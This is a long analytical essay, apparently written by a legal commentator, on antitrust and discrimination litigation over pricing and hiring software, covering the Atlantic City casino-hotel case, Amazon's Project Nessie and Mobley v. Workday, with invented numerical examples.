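The guests also alleged a financial motive. Atlantic City's casino-hotels had struggled with debt and weak cash flow for years after the 2008 recession, and the guests say that by mid-2018 the hotels had the market power and the incentive to recover their losses. The market had few competitors and was hard to enter. The Third Circuit counted this in the guests' favour, but it adds little by itself, since a struggling hotel would want higher rates whether or not it had an agreement with its rivals.

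The statements the guests attribute to Cendyn are more revealing. In a trade publication in May 2020, one of its former vice-presidents advised hotels to avoid "the infamous 'race to the bottom'" when competition becomes fierce. Cendyn also allegedly led discussions, which casino-hotel staff attended, on how to increase profits "while avoiding price wars". The court took this as a sign that the program could help the hotels avoid competing on price. The statements are good evidence of how Cendyn promoted its software. They would be stronger evidence against the hotels if discovery showed how the hotels' staff replied.

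The Third Circuit gave particular weight to the guests' allegation that each hotel knew the program based its rates on private data from all of them, and knew that the others understood this too. The court accepted that competitors may lawfully exchange information. But it saw few legitimate reasons for a hotel to let rivals benefit from data on its current prices and occupancy, so it treated the exchange as support for inferring that the hotels had agreed on prices. Crenshaw had reasoned similarly about the landlords.

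### What the guests didn't have to explain

Williams wanted more detail on how the program moved information from one hotel to another. The Third Circuit considered this unfair, because the software is a trade secret and the guests could not examine it before discovery. They had to allege what data the program received, which hotels' rates it used that data for and what the hotels knew about this, but did not have to describe the calculations linking the data to the rates.

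The court stressed that it was not making "any assumptions or conclusions" about how the software works, and that the guests will face a higher burden later. The California suit against Yardi failed at that later stage.

Kully and Kadoura argue that the court relied on a general suspicion of pricing software that went beyond anything in the complaint. The court opens its opinion by warning that AI lets firms collude in ways that were "inconceivable in 1890", when Congress passed the Sherman Act. Later, it supports its inference by observing that pricing algorithms "tend to rely on the collective input of data". Kully and Kadoura think this suspicion led the court to read the complaint less critically, and that other plaintiffs will get past motions to dismiss more easily if other courts adopt it.

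The criticism of the remark about collective data is fair. A pricing program can learn from a hotel's own bookings and its rivals' advertised prices, so even if such programs need a lot of data, that doesn't suggest this one used competitors' private data. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the court's promise to assume nothing about the software. But the guests had made specific allegations about Rainmaker, and these would probably have been enough without the general remarks.

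The court said there is nothing inherently wrong with using algorithms, and it cited a study by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, which found that better forecasts can make firms more tempted to undercut one another when demand is strong. It also took seriously a warning from the International Center for Law & Economics, which had asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formulas in Excel. The court answered that a spreadsheet used separately by each station doesn't collect the stations' private data and send back prices.

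### Do the two courts disagree?

Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings conflict, which matters because the Supreme Court is more likely to take a case when appeals courts have split on a question of law. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the cases nearly identical and sees a split. Arnold & Porter finds the rulings "largely reconcilable" because the guests in the two cases made different allegations. Paul, Weiss likewise emphasises in *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit never ruled on a hub-and-spoke claim.

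| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences raised prices | The hotels agreed to follow the software |
| Rivals' private data | No allegation that the software used them | Allegedly used to recommend every hotel's rates |
| Acceptance of rates | 90%, from Cendyn's marketing | About 90% at the hotels themselves |
| Overrides | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored each hotel |
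| When hotels signed up | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Dismissed | Goes forward |

Arnold & Porter seems to be right about the law. Bea assumed that the hotels had no agreement, and in a footnote about confidential information he anticipated the kind of allegation that persuaded the Third Circuit. Guests could still sue in Las Vegas, allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data and keep their hub-and-spoke claim without contradicting anything he decided. The courts come closest to disagreeing over the hotels' decision to charge more and fill fewer rooms, which Bea regarded as ordinary business and the Third Circuit regarded as a sign of collusion.

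The opposite results are also weak evidence of what the software was for. If Rainmaker combined private data in Atlantic City, it probably did so in Las Vegas too, unless Cendyn set it up differently there. The lawyers' choices about what to allege and appeal may have affected the results more than anything in the program did.

In August 2026 the lawyers Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that they expected the Atlantic City defendants to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. They thought the case would be attractive to the Court because the two casino-hotel cases involve the same vendor, product and industry, and because the Justice Department had supported the plaintiffs in algorithmic pricing cases under both Biden and Trump. But the Court generally prefers cases with a full factual record,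 and it may want to see what other appeals courts decide. *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (A&O Shearman, 2026) also notes that the Third Circuit sent the case back to the trial court. The next major step there would be discovery.

### Other hotels: when sharing data is not enough

Two more hotel cases failed before the Third Circuit ruled. In one, *Dai v. SAS Institute*, guests accused six national hotel operators of fixing prices through shared software. A federal court in California dismissed the case in July 2025, comparing the claims to those that trial judges had rejected in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). The Third Circuit has since reversed the Atlantic City decision, so part of that comparison no longer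 holds.

*Segal v. Amadeus IT Group* is more useful because the guest who sued did allege an exchange of private information. The defendants included eight operators of luxury hotel brands such as Ritz-Carlton and Four Seasons, according to an earlier opinion in the case from the Northern District of Illinois. The guest alleged that they used a product called Demand360 to exchange information about future occupancy, and that this helped them raise and stabilise their prices.

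The Illinois court dismissed the case on 31 March 2026, finding that exchanging information does not by itself violate antitrust law (Perlman, *Luxury Hotels, Amadeus Escape Info Exchange Case*, 2026). It accepted that sharing information can be evidence of a conspiracy but held that sharing alone is not enough to show an agreement (Duff on Hospitality Law, *Amazon and OpenAI Push Ahead While Amadeus Scores a Court Win*, 2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, so the guest cannot simply file an amended complaint, according to Paul, Weiss, which represented Loews Hotels (*Loews Hotels Wins Dismissal of Antitrust Class Action With Prejudice*, 2026).

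The Third Circuit would agree that sharing information is not illegal in itself. But the Atlantic City guests also alleged that the hotels let a common program turn the shared data into room rates and charged those rates nine times out of ten. A hotel that learns how full its rivals will be next month still has to decide what to charge. If it leaves that decision to the program its rivals use, and knows that they are doing the same, a court has much better grounds for inferring an agreement on price.

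## Amazon's Project Nessie: an algorithm that predicted which rivals would follow a price rise

The FTC alleges that Amazon used Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm it adopted in 2014, to predict which rival shops would copy a price rise, and then raised prices where it expected them to. Unlike the renters and hotel guests, who had to persuade judges that competitors had agreed, the FTC alleges no agreement in this claim. Without an agreement, a company can normally lead prices upwards legally, so the claim depends on what Amazon's staff wanted the program to achieve.

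The FTC sued in September 2023, and 18 states and Puerto Rico are suing alongside it. Judge John Chun, of the federal court in Seattle, let the Nessie claim go forward in 2024 on the allegations alone. The case has not gone to trial, so the FTC's account remains unproven.

### What the FTC alleges

Many online shops use software that tracks competitors' prices and matches them. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024) sets out allegations that Amazon ran experiments and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". Amazon then allegedly built Nessie to predict how likely the shop with the lowest price for a product was to follow an increase. When that shop was likely to follow, Amazon allegedly raised its price, and kept the new price once the shop had followed.

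In its *Complaint* (2023), the FTC says Amazon calculated that Nessie brought in more than $1 billion of extra profit from 2016 through 2018. Amazon estimated the extra profit for 2018 at $334 million, including nearly $57 million from books, according to ABC17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*. The FTC thinks shoppers lost more than Amazon gained, because customers of shops that followed Amazon's price rises also paid more.

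Amazon usually ran Nessie around the clock but paused it for the holiday season and for Prime Day, its annual sale, because "of increased media focus and customer traffic". In January 2017 it turned Nessie back on for twice as many products as before the holidays, to "recapture" the profit it had missed. Later that year it used Nessie more widely to help close a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profit. The pauses look like an attempt to avoid notice, and the FTC treats them that way, but they are slightly ambiguous because a shop also has an ordinary reason to keep its prices low when the most customers are comparing them.

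Amazon stopped using Nessie in 2019, which the FTC attributes to its own investigation. In January 2022 Doug Herrington, the head of Amazon's stores business, asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie", perhaps with "new targeting logic".

### What Amazon says it was for

Amazon's spokesman told Fortune (2023) that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised Nessie, an old program. He said Amazon had used it to stop its price matching from producing odd results in which "prices became so low that they were unsustainable". According to the fuller statement in Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, Nessie ran for a few years on some products but didn't work as intended, and Amazon scrapped it years ago.

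The problem he describes can happen. If one shop's software always undercuts by a few cents and another's always matches, the price can fall until both shops lose money, although neither owner wanted that. But the FTC alleges that Amazon was already profiting from the products whose prices Nessie raised. Amazon's sales records should show whether this is true. If it is true of most of the products, Nessie was mainly doing something other than reversing price cuts that had caused losses. The $1 billion is also hard to reconcile with a program that didn't work, unless Amazon intended it to do something other than raise profits.

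### When a price rise pays

In this invented example, Amazon and one rival both sell a kettle for $30. Each kettle costs Amazon $24, and Amazon is considering raising its price to $33.

| Amazon's price | Rival's price | Sold per day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | 100 | $600 |
| $33 | $33 | 95 | $855 |
| $33 | $30 | 40 | $360 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival follows, the expected daily profit from the higher price is 855*p* + 360(1 − *p*), or 360 + 495*p*. That exceeds $600 only if *p* is above about 48%.

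Suppose that Amazon sells 100 products like this one. For 30 of them the chance that the rival follows is 90%, and for the other 70 it is 20%. If Amazon raised all 100 prices, the average chance would be only 41%, and it would lose about $3,700 a day. If a program can identify the 30 products where the rival will probably follow, Amazon gains about $6,200 a day by raising only those prices.

Amazon could also try price rises without predicting whether rivals would follow. If it can drop the price back to $30 after a single bad day, a failed rise costs $240, whereas a successful one that lasts a month earns an extra $7,650. A rise is then worth trying even with a 4% chance of success. The Ninth Circuit made the same point in the guitar case. But with constant experiments, shoppers would keep finding cheaper kettles elsewhere, which the FTC alleges Amazon wanted to avoid. By targeting its increases,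 Amazon reduced "the chance that shoppers would catch on".

In this example the price rise loses money unless the rival follows, so a seller who makes it must be counting on the rival. But that is true of many ordinary price rises. A petrol station owner who raises prices often hopes that the station across the road will do the same.

### The Ethyl test

The Nessie claim rests on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". Section 5 covers everything the Sherman Act prohibits, and some conduct that comes close to violating the antitrust laws or goes against their spirit. The Supreme Court has called this standard of unfairness "elusive".

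A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, tried to pin it down in 1984 in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC*, usually called *Ethyl* after one of the companies. The FTC had objected to practices by makers of lead additives for petrol, such as announcing price increases well in advance, which made it easier for them to keep their prices in line without an agreement. The court set aside the FTC's order. It held that firms in a market with few sellers do not break the law merely by watching one another and charging the same price. Unless they have at least a tacit agreement, their conduct must show some sign of oppressiveness before the FTC can call it unfair. The court gave two examples of such a sign:

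- evidence that the company had an anticompetitive intent or purpose
- the lack of an independent legitimate business reason for what it did

Both concern the company's reasons for acting, and neither requires contact with a competitor. A company acting alone can therefore violate section 5, but evidence of its purpose must establish much of what an agreement establishes in a price-fixing case.

### How Chun applied it

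Amazon argued that the claim was out of date because it no longer used Nessie. Chun answered that a court can prohibit conduct that is likely to recur, and that by repeatedly switching Nessie off and on, Amazon had shown it was able and willing to use it again. Amazon also argued that only the FTC, in its own proceedings, could decide that a new kind of conduct was unfair. Chun disagreed because earlier cases, including *Ethyl*, had given courts a standard to apply. Law360 reported that the court confirmed in April 2025 that the FTC could bring the case without first holding an in-house proceeding.

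Amazon mainly argued that no precedent made a company liable for its rivals' uncoordinated reactions to a price it had set by itself. Chun read *Ethyl* to require the FTC to allege evidence of anticompetitive intent or purpose. He found that three allegations together met this requirement: Amazon's experiments had shown competitors matching its higher prices, it focused its increases on products where they were already matching it, and it could then charge more with less risk of shoppers noticing. He did not discuss whether Amazon had an independent business reason.

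This reasoning is open to two objections. First, the Second Circuit said in *Ethyl* that conduct is unfair only if it has an anticompetitive purpose or lacks a legitimate reason. That doesn't mean conduct with such a purpose is always unfair, but Chun came close to treating it that way. Second, the allegations he relied on mostly show that Amazon knew what its rivals would do and took advantage of it. If foresight and a wish for profit amounted to an anticompetitive purpose, every successful price leader would have one, and so would the petrol station owner. *Ethyl* itself protects companies that set prices with their rivals' reactions in mind.

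The objections are good, but they weaken the reasoning more than the result. The FTC also alleged that Amazon designed Nessie for the "sole purpose" of manipulating other shops into raising their prices, and that it had no valid justification. Chun had to assume that any facts supporting those claims were true, and he couldn't yet weigh Amazon's explanation about unsustainable prices. Building a program to find and exploit rivals' matching software is also more deliberate than raising a price and hoping rivals follow, although it is unsettled how much weight the law should give that difference. At trial the FTC will need evidence that the people who built and ran Nessie aimed to raise rivals' prices. Such evidence may not exist for a learning program that reaches high prices without anyone having given it that goal.

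### The price-copying system

The FTC and the states also challenge the software that Amazon uses to copy other shops' prices. This is part of their claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits a company from maintaining a monopoly by anticompetitive means. They allege that Amazon copies the lowest price it finds but never goes below it, and that when that price rises, Amazon automatically raises its own without considering whether a lower price would win more business.

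Matching a rival's price cut helps the people who buy that day, but it can discourage the next cut because, as with the casino-hotels, a shop has little reason to charge less if it expects its rivals to match it at once.

Fast matching has this effect whether Amazon's managers wanted to discourage discounts or only to keep their customers. The FTC therefore relies on a statement by Jeff Wilke, who used to run Amazon's consumer business. According to the complaint, Wilke explained that the algorithm helped Amazon avoid a "perfectly competitive market" in which rivals keep lowering their prices. He said Amazon would "never move first" in cutting a price and would copy every change to the penny, so "prices will go up". In another passage of the complaint, quoted by GeekWire, the FTC says Wilke believes the algorithm worked as he had envisioned.

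Wilke's statement is unusually direct evidence of what a pricing program was for, if his full testimony supports it. The FTC paraphrases most of the statement and quotes only short phrases, and a remark about game theory could describe either how a market behaves or what someone wants from it. Nessie also went further than the policy Wilke described, because it raised Amazon's price first instead of waiting for others to change theirs, as the copying system did.

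Amazon defended its price matching as discounting above cost, which the Supreme Court generally protects. Chun replied that the plaintiffs were not complaining that Amazon's prices were too low. He quoted Wilke's statement and cited *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court treated evidence of intent as relevant to whether a monopolist's conduct is fairly described as exclusionary. In the monopoly claim, intent therefore helps a court interpret conduct that allegedly shut out competitors. The Nessie claim depends much more on intent, because the conduct is little more than Amazon raising its own prices.

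### A "predictive pricing tool"

In March 2025 Chun appeared to take the opposite view of Nessie. New Jersey and Pennsylvania had argued that Amazon's secret use of it also violated their consumer-protection laws. His *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) permanently dismissed these claims.

New Jersey had to show that Nessie could mislead shoppers. Chun thought it could not, because it "merely predicts" whether other shops will follow. Shoppers also see Amazon's price before buying and can look elsewhere. If other shops charge the same price, he attributed that to "broader market forces". He also found that Amazon had no duty to tell customers how it set its prices.

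Pennsylvania cited a case in which a company had concealed from the people it dealt with that it had agreements with a competitor. Chun distinguished that case because Nessie was "a predictive pricing tool rather than an agreement". Pennsylvania also objected to Amazon's assurances that it strives for low and competitive prices, but Chun considered these too vague to be deceptive. Pennsylvania then argued that its claim should survive because the federal claim had. Chun rejected this because the state law is narrower than section 5 and, for a claim like this one, requires fraud or deception.

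The two rulings are compatible because a company can show every customer an accurate price and still be trying to weaken competition among shops. It makes no difference that Nessie only made predictions, since people can use a prediction for a purpose. If somebody commissioned a forecast of when a house would be empty, for example, a court would want to know why.

Chun's later wording is harder to reconcile with his finding that the FTC had adequately alleged an anticompetitive purpose. Six months after that finding, in 2025, he wrote that the use of Nessie was "too attenuated from any anticompetitive ends" to create a duty to disclose it. He was writing about disclosure under Pennsylvania law, so the remark doesn't undo the earlier ruling. Amazon could still quote it at trial, along with the remark about market forces, to argue that rivals made their own choices.

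### Deleted messages

Internal messages matter more here than in a case about the effects of a practice, because so much depends on purpose. The plaintiffs say some messages are gone. In a 2024 court filing, *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion to Compel Documents Related to Spoliation*, the FTC said that Amazon executives kept deleting messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, after receiving a letter with instructions for Amazon to preserve evidence. According to Global Relay's report on a later FTC filing, some executives had set their messages to disappear after as little as ten seconds.

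In January 2026 the FTC and the states asked Chun to penalise Amazon for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. They also accused it of deliberately deleting "raw" notes of business meetings for years (MLex, *US FTC, states move for spoliation sanctions in Amazon antitrust case*, 2026). They wanted him to assume that Amazon had used disappearing messages to hide the anticompetitive nature of its rules (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, case timeline). Amazon called the accusations reckless and said it had hidden nothing and Signal was never a regular way of doing business there.

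Under the federal rules, a judge may presume that lost electronic messages were unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to keep them from the other side. Deleting messages out of habit is not enough. Chun granted the request in part on 29 April 2026 but sealed the order (MLex, *US FTC partially wins bid for spoliation sanctions against Amazon*, 2026), so the public doesn't know what penalty he imposed or whether he will presume anything about the missing messages. The dispute as reported also centres on Amazon's rules for sellers, so a presumption might not extend to Nessie. In July he ordered Amazon to hand over several documents that it had wrongly withheld as confidential legal advice and to check its other documents again.

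### The trial

Chun is due to try the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, so he will have to decide what Nessie was for (Rhodes 2026, *Price Fixing*). On 16 October 2026, Amazon asked him to dismiss part of the case before trial (Action Network, *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*). The FTC filed its own motion the same day, arguing among other things that Amazon had contractually barred sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere until 2019. The last replies are due on 23 December, and Chun has not ruled on either motion.

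The Seattle trial date could still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that a California judge has called the planned January start of a separate trial against Amazon unrealistic, and that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether the Seattle trial should move as well.

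## Workday: an intent claim fails and an effects claim goes forward

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, accusing its screening tools of discriminating by race, age and disability. The FTC's claim about Nessie depends on what Amazon's staff intended, but US discrimination law sometimes lets a plaintiff win without proving intent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the claim about its tools' effects proceed. Her rulings so far concern whether the allegations are sufficient and who may sue together. No court has found that the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

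### The applications

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts his allegations that Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor, and that he applied to Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50.

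One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes this and told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its tools to use or even identify race, age or disability.

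### Why the claim of intent failed

In July 2024 Lin accepted that Mobley had plausibly alleged that he was qualified and that Workday's software could have inferred his race and age from his college and graduation year. But a disparate treatment claim depends on what people intended, and Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that anyone at Workday wanted the tools to reject Black or older applicants. He argued that Workday knew about the tools' effects, but Lin said that under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing that a policy will hurt a protected group is not enough to show intent.

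An explicit age limit in the code would have been enough to support the intent claim, because it is strong evidence of purpose, like Coscia's cancellation triggers. In an earlier case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

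Lin said Mobley could ask to restore the claim if discovery revealed evidence of intent. Examples would be a message proposing to score graduation years to get younger recruits, or proof that Workday had added a neutral-looking input because it screened out Black applicants. Records showing only that the tools rejected more Black applicants would not be enough to restore the claim.

### Keeping a tool after learning what it does

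If Workday's engineers tested a tool, found that it rejected far more Black applicants than white ones, and kept selling it, they would know what was going to happen. That would count as knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*, but US discrimination law generally requires more.

The leading case on discriminatory purpose is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked qualified veterans above all other candidates for government jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest exam score for one post but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislators knew that the rule would hurt women. The Supreme Court still upheld it, because discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a policy at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on a group.

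*Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but courts apply much the same idea to employment statutes. The word "reaffirming" means that a decision to keep a tool can be discriminatory even if the original decision to build it was innocent. But if the engineers kept it because it predicted job performance well, they acted in spite of the effect.

Knowledge of a harm can still be evidence of purpose. The Court accepted that when a harm is inevitable, this can be strong evidence that somebody wanted it, but it thought the wish to reward veterans explained the Massachusetts rule. A company would find its choice harder to explain if it had rejected a version of its tool that was just as accurate, cost no more and had a much smaller racial gap. European courts, by contrast, can find direct discrimination without a discriminatory motive.

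### Why the effects claim survived

For the disparate impact claim, Mobley had to allege a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and connect the two. Lin found he had done all three. The practice was screening by Workday's algorithms, which he alleged had a common discriminatory component even though employers configured them differently. She inferred the disparity and its cause from his rejections across many industries, the late-night emails, and his allegations about biased training data.

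This was enough for a motion to dismiss, but it is thin evidence. Mobley did not allege who got the jobs, and a long run of rejections means little unless we know how often other applicants succeed. According to the plaintiffs' figures, which BIN 1230 reports, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently faced those odds, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would have been about one in 2,700. If the jobs he wanted made only one offer for every 50 applications, the chance would have been about one in eight.

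A rejection within an hour is also better evidence of automation than of AI. An employer's system could automatically reject everyone who lacks a required licence, and email them at 1:50 in the morning, without scoring anybody. This distinction mattered later in the case.

### How Workday became an agent

Workday argued that employers make hiring decisions and that it only sells them software. But the federal employment statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer has handed it a function that employers traditionally perform. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had done this by letting its tools reject some candidates and recommend others.

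Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs. The statutes do not distinguish between the two, and earlier cases had looked at the job an employer delegated, not how the agent did it. In one of those cases, an outside company had calculated lower retirement benefits for women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, that company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program to do the same calculations.

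At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and supplies it to employers without telling them. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what the tool was doing to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

Lin did not think every software company was an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the employer alone makes the decision. She also rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates for employers.

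An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but employers cannot inspect Workday's proprietary rules, which makes it harder to treat Workday as their agent. Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control an agent is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it, and that Workday's customers can change settings, override results or cancel the contract. But customers can also cancel a contract with an email provider, so this does not distinguish Workday from the suppliers Lin excluded. Chang also proposes a better test, "decisional weight", under which the vendor is effectively making the decision if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations.

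As with the casino-hotels, a high acceptance rate may only mean that people trust the tool. The rate shows how much influence the tool has, but not that the tool treats anyone unfairly.

### Counting the effect

US enforcement agencies adopted a rough test for disparate impact, the four-fifths rule, in guidelines from 1978. They generally see evidence of adverse impact when a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The guidelines do not apply to age, though experts can make the same comparison between age groups.

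In this invented example, a tool screens 2,000 applicants for similar jobs.

| Applicants | Screened | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Black | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |

Dividing 21 by 30 gives 70%, so the tool fails. It would pass if it advanced at least 240 Black applicants. The calculation does not change if the employer later hires equal numbers from each group. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a fair overall result does not excuse a discriminatory stage in the selection process.

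The rule is a poor test of whether a gap arose by chance. If the tool had screened only ten people from each group and advanced three white applicants and two Black ones, the ratio would be 67%, but advancing one more Black applicant would close the gap. In the larger example, the gap is about 4.6 standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce. Courts often look for at least two or three.

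A large number of applications creates the opposite problem. If a tool screened 100,000 people from each group and advanced 30% of one and 29% of the other, the lower rate would be 97% of the higher one, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet the gap would be almost five standard deviations. Workday handles so many applications that even small differences could be statistically significant, and a court would have to decide whether they were large enough to matter.

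Combining employers' data can also create a false gap. Suppose two employers use the same tool and each advances white and Black applicants at the same rate.

| Employer | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Both | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

Neither employer shows any difference, but the combined ratio is only 43% because more Black applicants applied to the employer that advanced fewer people. Experts therefore need to compare people who applied for the same or similar jobs before combining results across Workday's customers.

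### Justification and the search for an alternative

Under Title VII, a defendant can justify a practice that produces a disparity by proving that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Suppose the tool in the first example favours people without gaps in their employment. Its maker might show that 60 of every 100 people it advances turn out to be good at the job, compared with 40 of every 100 applicants picked at random.

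Plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it. They might rerun the tool without the data on employment gaps and find that it advances 28% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, a ratio of 89%, and that 59 of every 100 people it advances do well. The employer would then have to explain why one extra good recruit in 100 justified a much larger racial gap.

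Software makes this search easier because experts can test many versions of it on the same applications, which they can't do with a human interviewer. But someone has to pay for the tests and obtain the data. It is also unclear whose refusal should count when an employer cannot change a vendor's model and the vendor does not do the hiring.

Employers can defend against age claims more easily because they only have to prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court has held that this does not require them to look for a less harmful alternative. Mobley's case has advanced furthest on its age claim, so Workday may have the easier defence against the claim that involves the most people.

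### How training finds proxies

Workday says its tools do not use race or age. That would be a defense if the company were accused of programming them to do so, but it is a weaker defense against a disparate impact claim, because a learning program can pick up proxies for them that nobody chose.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, explains how a program can pick up bias from the data used to train it. To train a hiring program, someone must define a good employee, often by using past decisions or managers' ratings. If managers gave older workers unfairly low ratings, the program learns to predict those unfair ratings. Removing age from the data may not help, because graduation year carries much of the same information. If the company removes that too, the program can use the length of a career or the names of outdated software.

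Barocas and Selbst also doubted that disparate impact law would address most of these problems. An employer can defend a program by showing that it predicts the chosen measure of success, even if that measure is biased. The choice of measure may therefore deserve more scrutiny than the program's accuracy.

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) describes a problem that remains even if the records are fair. Sometimes a forbidden trait really does predict what a company wants to know, and the data contain no better measure of the underlying cause. For example, a life insurer might be barred from using genetic test results, but a program trained to predict early deaths could still learn to charge more to members of an online support group for carriers of a cancer gene. If the insurer removed group membership from the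 data, the program would tend to find a less obvious substitute.

In such a case, training selects a piece of data partly because it tracks the forbidden trait. That resembles the "because of" standard in *Feeney*, except that no person made the choice. The engineers may have wanted only accurate predictions, so a claim based on their intent would probably fail.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Workday. A tool that only compares skills with a job posting is less likely to reproduce a manager's bias than one trained on past hiring decisions. The plaintiffs will need to show what data each tool used and how that data affected its scores.

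### From one applicant to a collective

In May 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people must choose to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend.

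Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. At this preliminary stage, the plaintiffs only had to make substantial allegations that Workday had treated them under a common policy. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought.

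Workday then argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Two other federal appeals courts read the law that way, but Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. Workday had pointed out that Congress tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants, but Lin noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. Workday also relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges need not defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. According to HR Dive, Lin answered that an earlier decision in favour of applicants had not depended on such deference, and that she could still find the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive.

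The judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately, reasoning that an appeal now would not bring the case materially closer to an end, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). The Ninth Circuit could still side with Workday later, which would leave the collective without a federal age claim because the intent claim is gone.

The March ruling also dismissed a disability claim by an applicant with asthma who had survived cancer, because she had not alleged how the tools disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that screening software could detect such illnesses. The applicant then alleged that the software could use proxies such as medical leave or career gaps that fit a pattern of treatment. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in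 *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed this amendment in June. She also let claims under California law proceed, holding that Workday could be directly liable for what it did from its headquarters there.

#### The dispute over who was scored

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them.

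Workday also says the plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a good objection to inferring discrimination from rejections alone, but it does not show that the tools are free of discrimination. People join a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so their experiences will look similar everywhere. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. If older applicants did worse relative to younger ones only where the feature was on, that would suggest the software was the cause.

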